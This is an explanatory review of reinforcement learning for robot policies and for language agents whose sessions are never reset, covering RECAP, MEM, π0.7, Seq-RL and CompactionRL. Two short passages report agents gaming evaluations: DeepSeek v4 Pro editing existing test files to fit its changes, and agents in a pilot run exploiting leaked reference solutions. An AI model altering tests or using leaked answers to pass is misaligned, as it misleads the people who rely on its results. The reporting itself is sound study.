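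One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. A third assembled and labeled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory. These runs show impressive endurance, but they don't replace the measured success rates.

### The human work that remained

An operator was ready to step in during 39% of the additional laundry attempts, 51% of the espresso attempts and 38% of the box attempts. People also had to provide the first demonstrations, judge every result and set up the next attempt.

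In a test on T-shirts and shorts in the conference version, the model did worse when trained without the robot's own attempts. The 2025 paper reports no corrections for this task, so the test mainly shows that practice adds something to demonstrations. How much the corrections contributed to the espresso and laundry results is unknown. Amin and colleagues write only that the balance between practice and corrections depends on the task and that using both generally worked best.

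### Why physical credit assignment is harder

Nobody can return a crumpled shirt to exactly its earlier shape, whereas software can reset an ALFWorld house. A robot therefore can't directly compare two ways of grasping the same fold, or make the groups of attempts from an identical start that GRPO needs. RECAP has to rely on its value function to estimate what would usually have happened.

Data also arrive slowly. If all 960 box attempts in one round ran to the ten-minute limit, they would take 160 robot-hours, not counting time to reset the scene, and produce about 29 million time steps. Craftax-Classic produces about 35 times as many steps in under an hour. Computing is a smaller obstacle, since each round of RECAP training took about 200 hours of processor time on average, which a cluster can finish quickly.

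Success labels are less certain for laundry than for a game, because people judge the quality of the fold and where the robot puts it. Suppose they are wrong 5% of the time. If the robot truly succeeds in 90% of attempts, about a third of the attempts labeled as failures will be successes. If it succeeds in 97%, that share rises to 63%. Label errors therefore matter more as the robot improves, because real failures become rare.

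Some mistakes also can't be undone. In one failed attempt shown by Amin and colleagues, the robot opened a refrigerator and then tipped over a water filter. Yao Maoqing, an executive at the robot maker AgiBot, warned at a forum in Shanghai in July 2026 that a single failure can destroy parts or even a whole robot, according to 董 in the Chinese news report *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. The risk of such damage limits exploration. RECAP tries new movements only through the policy's randomness and the operators' interventions, so it is unlikely to discover a very different way of doing a task.

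*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that collect data faster by pooling it to improve a shared policy. When a robot fails, the system looks for successful attempts relevant to that situation and trains the policy to imitate them. After an initial stage of human instruction, it needs no new demonstrations or corrections. The method can learn only from solutions that some robot in the fleet has already found, but this is much less limiting with 96 robots than with three or four.

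### Practice in simulation

A simulator removes most of these obstacles. It can start many attempts from the same scene, check success automatically and let the robot drop things without damage. This makes GRPO practical again. According to the survey of the field in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SimpleVLA-RL, by Haozhan Li, Yuxin Zuo and colleagues (2025), scores whole attempts and trains a VLA with a variant of GRPO. The survey also covers a 2025 comparison by Jijia Liu and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning beat imitation in unfamiliar environments and with new objects and textures. That makes sense, because practice takes the robot through many situations that demonstrations leave out.

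*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies PPO in simulation to models that use flow matching. Such methods get around the missing action probability by working with the separate steps in which the model turns random numbers into a movement. A drawback, according to the paper, is that PPO trains the action expert only at the steps used during practice, while imitation trains it over the whole continuous range.

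Success in a simulator is a different measure from RECAP's. A policy that works with new simulated textures may still fail with real cloth, which stretches and sticks in ways that the software only approximates. RECAP avoids this problem because it trains and tests on the same kind of machine in the same setting, but its results therefore provide little evidence of how it would perform in other settings.

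The two approaches could work together. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robot training will follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. He proposes basing the simulations on the real world and then returning the trained policy to real robots. Vedder also worked on Physical Intelligence's later models, so not everyone involved in that work expects practice on real machines to be the main route.

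### Remembering what has left the camera's view

A robot that acts only on its current images loses track of an object once someone shuts it in a drawer. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with π0.6, the model on which π\*0.6 is based. A person put an object in one of four drawers, and the robot had to open the right one. Without memory, it succeeded 25% of the time, the same rate as guessing. It also did no better than chance (50%) at deciding whether to add another scoop of coffee.

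MEM gives the robot two kinds of memory. The first is recent video, usually six frames taken one second apart. For some tasks, the researchers extended this to 18 frames covering 54 seconds. The network compresses the video into the same number of tokens it would use for a single moment, because the robot moves badly if processing takes too long. The second kind of memory is a short written summary, such as "I placed three bowls in the top right cabinet", which the model rewrites as it works. The summary helps the robot keep track of tasks lasting up to 15 minutes, including cleaning a kitchen and collecting the ingredients for a recipe.

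These long tasks required both the video and the summary. Without video, the robot sometimes lost track of how long it had been washing a plate and kept going indefinitely. Without the summary, it could lose its place in a recipe or forget to close a door. A plain list of all past instructions worked much worse than the summary, probably because a struggling robot repeats "pick up bowl" many times, which almost never happens in the demonstrations. MEM leaves the summary unchanged until the robot has picked up the bowl.

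MEM was the only method compared that did well on every kind of memory tested. But the long household tests used only ten attempts per policy and task, so the standard error of a success rate could be as high as 16 percentage points.

Memory also makes corrections more useful. In one test, the robot couldn't tell which way a refrigerator door opened. The researchers trained it on examples in which a person tried the wrong side first and then the right one. They kept the failed attempt in the video memory, and the robot learned to switch sides after a failure. A model without memory trained on the same examples couldn't do this reliably because it had no record of which side it had already tried.

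MEM learns to write summaries by imitating text that a language model wrote about labeled demonstrations. No reward depends on whether a summary is true. MEM also records events as facts, without the degrees of uncertainty that Agent-BRACE used.

### From specialists to one general model

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained π0.7, a single, more general model of about 5 billion parameters, on demonstrations, human videos and earlier robots' attempts, including those that π\*0.6 made during its reinforcement learning. π0.7 also has MEM's video memory. Without further training for any specific task, it matched the π\*0.6 specialists at espresso, laundry and boxes, and had higher throughput on diverse laundry and box building.

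π0.7 extends the idea behind RECAP's labels. Each training example comes with the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the robot was making a mistake. In use, the model receives a fast target time, a quality of 5 and "Mistake: false". These labels allow it to learn from poor attempts without copying them, but people have to supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes.

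Removing either the labels or the robots' own attempts made the model worse on every task from the π\*0.6 study, especially in throughput. The second test removed all of the robots' own attempts, not only those from reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the benefit of the specialists' training from the benefit of seeing more varied situations.

General training also let π0.7 fold a T-shirt using a robot with two longer, heavier arms, for which the researchers had collected no laundry data. It did about as well as expert human operators did on their first tries with that robot.

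Reinforcement learning on individual tasks continues alongside this. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a faster method that improves throughput on precise tasks with a few hours of robot data. In October, it began letting other companies fine-tune its newest models on their own robots (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Ordinary deployment data can help even without reinforcement learning. When Physical Intelligence added a partner's laundry data to the pre-training of π0.6, human interventions per load fell by half.

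## Sessions that are never reset: carrying state from task to task

Most of the agents described so far start every task with an empty history. In everyday use, a coding or personal assistant may work through many requests in one session, keeping its earlier conversation, notes and scripts. In *No Reset*, published by Meta on 30 November, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) measured how this carried-over state affects agents and then trained an agent for such sessions.

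### The same tasks with and without a reset

Froger and colleagues ran every task two ways. In a fresh session, the agent starts with no earlier conversation or files. In a sequence, it works through a list of tasks without a reset. The tasks and graders are the same both times, so the difference in success measures the overall effect of carrying state from task to task.

They used two existing benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, which differ in what carries over:

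| | GAIA2 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Finding information (Search) or making changes (Execution) on a simulated phone | Fixing reported problems in software |
| Size | 255 tasks in 20 sequences of 4 to 20 | 420 tasks in 11 sequences of up to 40 |
| Carries over | Conversation, memory, files and the contents of the phone's apps | Conversation and the agent's own files |
| Reset before each task | Nothing | The software, to the version that has the reported problem |

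If an agent deletes the wrong calendar event in GAIA2, the event stays deleted for later tasks. The researchers ordered the tasks so that completing one correctly never makes a later one impossible, and they dropped 65 of the 160 Execution tasks because they couldn't fit them into such an order. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent's earlier code changes disappear, so bad code can't build up, but the agent can still carry a wrong idea about the code into later tasks.

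The closest earlier test, *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), joined two to four desktop tasks into chains. The best agent completed 31% of the chains. That number is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent with an independent 68% chance of completing each task would also finish 31% of three-task chains. Comparing each task in a chain with a fresh run of the same task avoids this problem.

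### Similar averages, less consistent results

The table shows the change in average success, in percentage points, from fresh sessions to sequences:

| Model | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −2.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 | −6.3 | −6.1 | −5.9 |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed near their baselines, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse on all three sets. Its drop on Execution could be chance, but the other two are too large for that. All three models are older than today's best, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

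Froger and colleagues also counted the tasks that a model completed in every run, out of five runs on GAIA2 and three on SWE-Bench Pro. This measure of consistency fell in 8 of the 9 comparisons. On Execution, for example, GPT-5.4's average fell by only 2.7 points, but the share of tasks it always completed fell from 47.4% to 33.7%. The share it completed at least once didn't change. Consistency probably fell because fresh runs of a task all start from the same point, while each run in a sequence follows a different history that the agent produced.

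The paper's example of this effect contains a mistake. It reports that GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro hardly changed, at 53.6%, while the share of tasks it solved on all three attempts fell by 7.6 points to 36.9%. But the model solved only 60.2% of the tasks at least once. If it solved 36.9% three times and the rest of those at most twice, its average can't be higher than 52.4%. If the 53.6% and 60.2% figures are right, the share solved on all three attempts fell by at most 4.1 points.

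All three models also did less work per task, writing 20–60% fewer output tokens than in fresh sessions. On GAIA2 the drop began with the second task, long before the context was full. The total cost may not fall as much, because the model has a longer history to read. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models opened 24–32% fewer files and started editing sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did this without losing accuracy, presumably because they had already seen the code. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its output the most and made broad changes early. It also edited existing test files to fit its changes, doing so 542 times compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

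### A belief stored in a file

In one GAIA2 sequence, an agent needed the user's contacts, which the phone returns ten at a time. It wrote a script that collects them and stops at 130 records. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent reused it in later tasks.

The number 130 is an assumption about the contact list's length, and nothing in the script marks it as uncertain. If the list has 150 contacts, the script leaves out the last 20 without an error message. An agent that looks for one of those 20 people in the output will conclude that the user doesn't know them.

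Another agent wrote a script that reads the total number of contacts from each reply and continues until it has them all, so it still works if the list grows between runs.

Across 1,574 runs in which agents used scripts to page through records like this, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time when the script had a fixed limit and 86.7% of the time when it checked for completeness. The fixed limits may not explain the whole difference, because the figures combine three models and many tasks, and a model that writes the safer script may also be more careful in other ways.

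In the file-lock experiment, a stale note could do harm only until the task ended. A saved script can affect every later task, and its errors may persist even after it is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule can return after it is deleted. The agent follows the rule, stores a record of what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record. In the contacts example, a record of finding 130 contacts could lead the agent to write down that the user has 130 contacts.

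Their remedy is to store only the records and their outcomes. For each task, the agent writes new guidance from them if needed, then discards it. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent completed 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks this way, compared with 41.6% when it reused stored records directly, 42.7% when it stored rules and 33.3% when it used both. With the stronger Gemma-4-31B, all four methods scored between 92.7% and 97.3%. The method also learns which kind of guidance to write for each task, so the gain may not come from discarding the guidance. Errors in the records can still carry over to new tasks, as *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) had found when agents reused faulty past runs on similar tasks.

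An agent can also carry a shortcut from one task to the next when its session is never reset. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a faulty setup left the reference solutions in the software's hidden history. The agents found them during the early tasks, and by the third task they succeeded every time. This never happened in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had discovered.

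### Why changing the context size didn't help

To test whether agents do worse in sequences because compaction loses information, Froger and colleagues raised the context limit on SWE-Bench Pro from 200,000 tokens to 1 million, enough to keep almost the whole session. Every model did worse with the larger limit. The drop relative to fresh sessions grew from 0.2 to 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, from 0.8 to 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and from 6.1 to 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro.

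A long input can lower accuracy even when the model finds everything it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out the facts and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Performance also dropped when the filler was only blank space. These were small or older models. In the SWE-Bench Pro sessions, input length is only one possible cause, because the agents also did even less work per task with the larger window. The experiment can't separate the two.

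Compacting earlier, with the window cut to 32,000 tokens on GAIA2, lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions. In sequences, three of the six scores fell by about 7 points and the other three hardly changed. Two of the three models now wrote more in sequences than in fresh sessions, because they had to work out again what the summaries had dropped. But Opus 4.6 scored 5.6 points higher on Search in sequences than in fresh sessions, perhaps because its saved scripts survived compaction.

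The researchers tested the larger window only on SWE-Bench Pro and the smaller one only on GAIA2, so a size in between might suit a given kind of task. But with a window of any size, the agent still has to decide which parts of its history to trust, so Froger and colleagues turned to training.

### Seq-RL: training after a long history

Their method, Seq-RL, trains an agent in the middle of a session. The untrained model works through GAIA2-style tasks until it has a history of about 100,000 tokens. It completes only about a quarter of them, so the history contains many mistakes. The researchers then save the complete state of the agent and the phone.

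From this saved state, the model makes eight separate attempts at the next six tasks, again without a reset. Training adjusts the model only for what it writes during these six tasks, including any summaries. All eight attempts reuse the same earlier history, which takes much less compute than generating a new one for each attempt.

Each task first earns a local reward r, of which 85% depends on success and 15% on how closely the agent's changes match the required ones. The training reward for task i then includes the later tasks:

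Rᵢ = 0.85 × rᵢ + 0.15 × (average r of the later tasks)

The last task gets only its own r. The algorithm turns these rewards into advantages by subtracting a single average, taken over all eight attempts and all six tasks.

Suppose two attempts both complete the first task, with r = 1. In one, the agent saves a contacts script that checks for completeness, and four of the next five tasks succeed. In the other, it saves the script that stops at 130, and only two of the next five succeed. If a failed task has r = 0, the rewards for the first task are

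0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 4/5 = 0.97

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 2/5 = 0.91

With an average of 0.44, the advantages are +0.53 and +0.47, so training reinforces the careless script almost as strongly as the careful one. Even this small difference is noisy, because the later tasks can fail for reasons unrelated to the script.

However, each later task also has its own reward, so an agent that checks the old script and succeeds gets a higher reward than one that trusts it and fails. The model can therefore learn to check what it finds in its history, even if later rewards are not credited to the task that created it.

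Froger and colleagues trained the model Muse Glimmer-30B on 9,600 tasks. When each task began in a fresh session, the average local reward hardly rose, from 0.537 to 0.555. When the same tasks came after the long history, it rose from 0.232 to 0.443. The long history made familiar tasks hard enough for the model to learn from them again.

### The long history did most of the work

Seq-RL trained only on phone tasks, so SWE-Bench Pro tests whether the skill carries over to a new subject and different software. The researchers also trained versions that lacked one or both of the method's main parts:

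| Training | Long history | Six tasks in a row | Fresh sessions | Sequences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single-task RL | no | no | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single-task RL after a long history | yes | no | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Seq-RL without the long history | no | yes | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Seq-RL without credit for later tasks | yes | yes | not reported | 39.1% | – |
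| Full Seq-RL | yes | yes | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Seq-RL cut the loss from persistence to 6.0 points, compared with 21.9 for ordinary single-task training. Nearly all of this improvement came from training with a long history. A model trained on one task at a time after such a history reached 41.3%, which differs from the full method by 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. The two were also close on GAIA2, at 92.1% and 92.5% on Search and 85.1% and 86.3% on Execution.

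Training on six tasks in a row mainly made the agent more efficient. On SWE-Bench Pro, the full method used about 8,700 output tokens per task, 41% fewer than single-task training with the long history. Training took more compute, about 25,000 GPU-hours compared with 19,000. Sequences can also partly replace the long history, since six tasks create some history of their own. This may be why Seq-RL without the frozen part still reached 36.9%.

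Credit for later tasks added little. Removing it lowered the SWE-Bench Pro score by 2.9 points. Froger and colleagues call this limited evidence because the error ranges overlap. Without this credit, Seq-RL also scored slightly below single-task training with the long history on all three sets. There is no obvious reason for sequences to hurt, so differences of 2 or 3 points here may be mostly noise.

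Seq-RL changed the agent's behavior as well as raising its score. As a session went on, the original model ran fewer tests and more often submitted no code change. After Seq-RL, the agent spent 2.7 turns per task on testing, compared with about 1.1 for the original model. It still wrote about half as much as in fresh sessions, so it kept much of the saving from familiarity.

Seq-RL also helped on MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later tasks depend on earlier ones. It raised success on the physics tasks from 35% to 55%, while single-task training lowered it to 25%. The researchers didn't include the version with only the long history in this test, so it's unclear whether the sequences mattered more.

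All these results come from one 30-billion-parameter model that started with an unusually large performance loss. None of the three larger models lost more than 6.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro with the same window, so they have less to gain. The tasks also ran in a fixed order, and the study doesn't separate the effects of corrupted app data, poor summaries, stale beliefs and reduced effort.

### When credit across tasks matters

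Credit for later tasks should be more valuable when an agent needs information from earlier ones to succeed. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) built tasks of this kind in *Connect the Dots*. In their version of the frozen lake game, the agent has four buttons and isn't told which direction each one moves it. The buttons can be arranged in 24 ways, and the arrangement stays the same for a series of four maps. After each map, the agent writes a hint for the next one.

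On a first map surrounded by holes, even a perfect player can only guess. Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18% to 45% on the first map and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The hints must account for much of that difference, because the maps are otherwise of the same kind.

Here the reward for each map is the plain average of its own result and all later ones. The first map's own result therefore counts for only a quarter of its reward, compared with 85% in Seq-RL. A hint earns only a small direct reward, for its format, so nearly all its credit comes from the maps that follow. Chen and colleagues compare each map only with maps at the same position in other attempts, so the first map isn't penalized just for being harder.

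They also warn that if an agent can solve every task from scratch, this kind of training may turn into ordinary single-task training. That could explain why credit for later tasks had so little effect in Seq-RL, since the agent can solve each GAIA2 task without anything from earlier ones.

Carrying state between tasks is an older idea than language agents. Chen and colleagues trace it to RL² (2016), in which a recurrent network kept its hidden state from one episode to the next. A written hint also carries information forward, but its length can vary and the model can reason before writing it.

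### Training the summaries

Seq-RL gives a summary the same reward as everything else the agent writes during a task, so it trains summaries only incidentally. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on summaries, though only within a single long task. After each compaction, the model continues with only its own summary, its instructions and the last two turns. CompactionRL uses PPO to train both the summaries and the ordinary actions on the final result.

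In a first experiment, the same model did all the coding, but its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote the summaries.

Compaction divides one attempt into segments, which complicates credit assignment. If the algorithm calculates advantages separately for each segment, it treats the final reward as if it came right at the end of every one. An early summary then gets too much credit for a success that came much later. CompactionRL corrects this by multiplying each segment's advantages by

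(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of tokens the agent writes after that segment. With γλ = 0.9999 and 10,000 later tokens, the factor is 0.37. Li and colleagues describe this as an approximation. It gives the final reward the right discount, but it also shrinks credit for improvements that the value network detected within the segment, which full generalized advantage estimation would not do. Even so, removing the correction lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified from 66.4% to 63.0%.

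To see what training the summaries adds, Li and colleagues also trained a version that compacts its history but learns only from its ordinary actions. All the scores here are with compaction switched on, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks:

| Training | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench |
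|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| RL without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| RL with compaction, summaries not trained | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| Full CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain came from practicing with compacted histories, much as most of Seq-RL's gain came from practicing after a long history. Training the summaries added only 1.9 and 1.5 points for the two models. On Terminal-Bench it added 4.5 and 7.8 points, almost the whole gain for one model and more than the whole gain for the other. Li and colleagues don't explain why the two benchmarks differ. The method was also used to help train GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

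The summaries became longer and more detailed during training, and a judge model rated them slightly higher than those from RL without compaction (3.52 against 3.30 out of 5). In one attempt, the model trained without compaction wrote a summary that gave an earlier database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later run had succeeded. The agent kept trying to fix a problem that no longer existed, and failed.

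The final result is still an indirect way to judge a summary, because many later actions also affect it. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026), which is unrelated to the robot method of the same name, adds a more direct test. After each compaction, it compares the probabilities the model gives to its next actions when it has the summary with those it would give if it still had the full history. The closer the two sets of probabilities are, the more reward the summary earns. A belief state can replace a history for a similar reason, but the standard there is the best possible behavior instead of the model's own behavior.

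The same comparison also trains the actions that follow. If having the full history makes the model more likely to open a certain file, training makes that action more likely with the summary too. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a window of 32,000 tokens, the two signals together raised success on a web research benchmark from 58.2% to 62.8% and on SWE-bench Verified from 46.8% to 51.1%. Rewarding the summaries alone changed the scores by −1.5 and +1.1 points, so most of the benefit depended on training the later actions.

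Using the full history as the standard makes sense only while the model can handle that history well. That is reasonable to assume at 32,000 tokens, where Jiang and colleagues compact. But in the million-token sessions on SWE-Bench Pro, the same method would train the agent to imitate the behavior that had made it less accurate.
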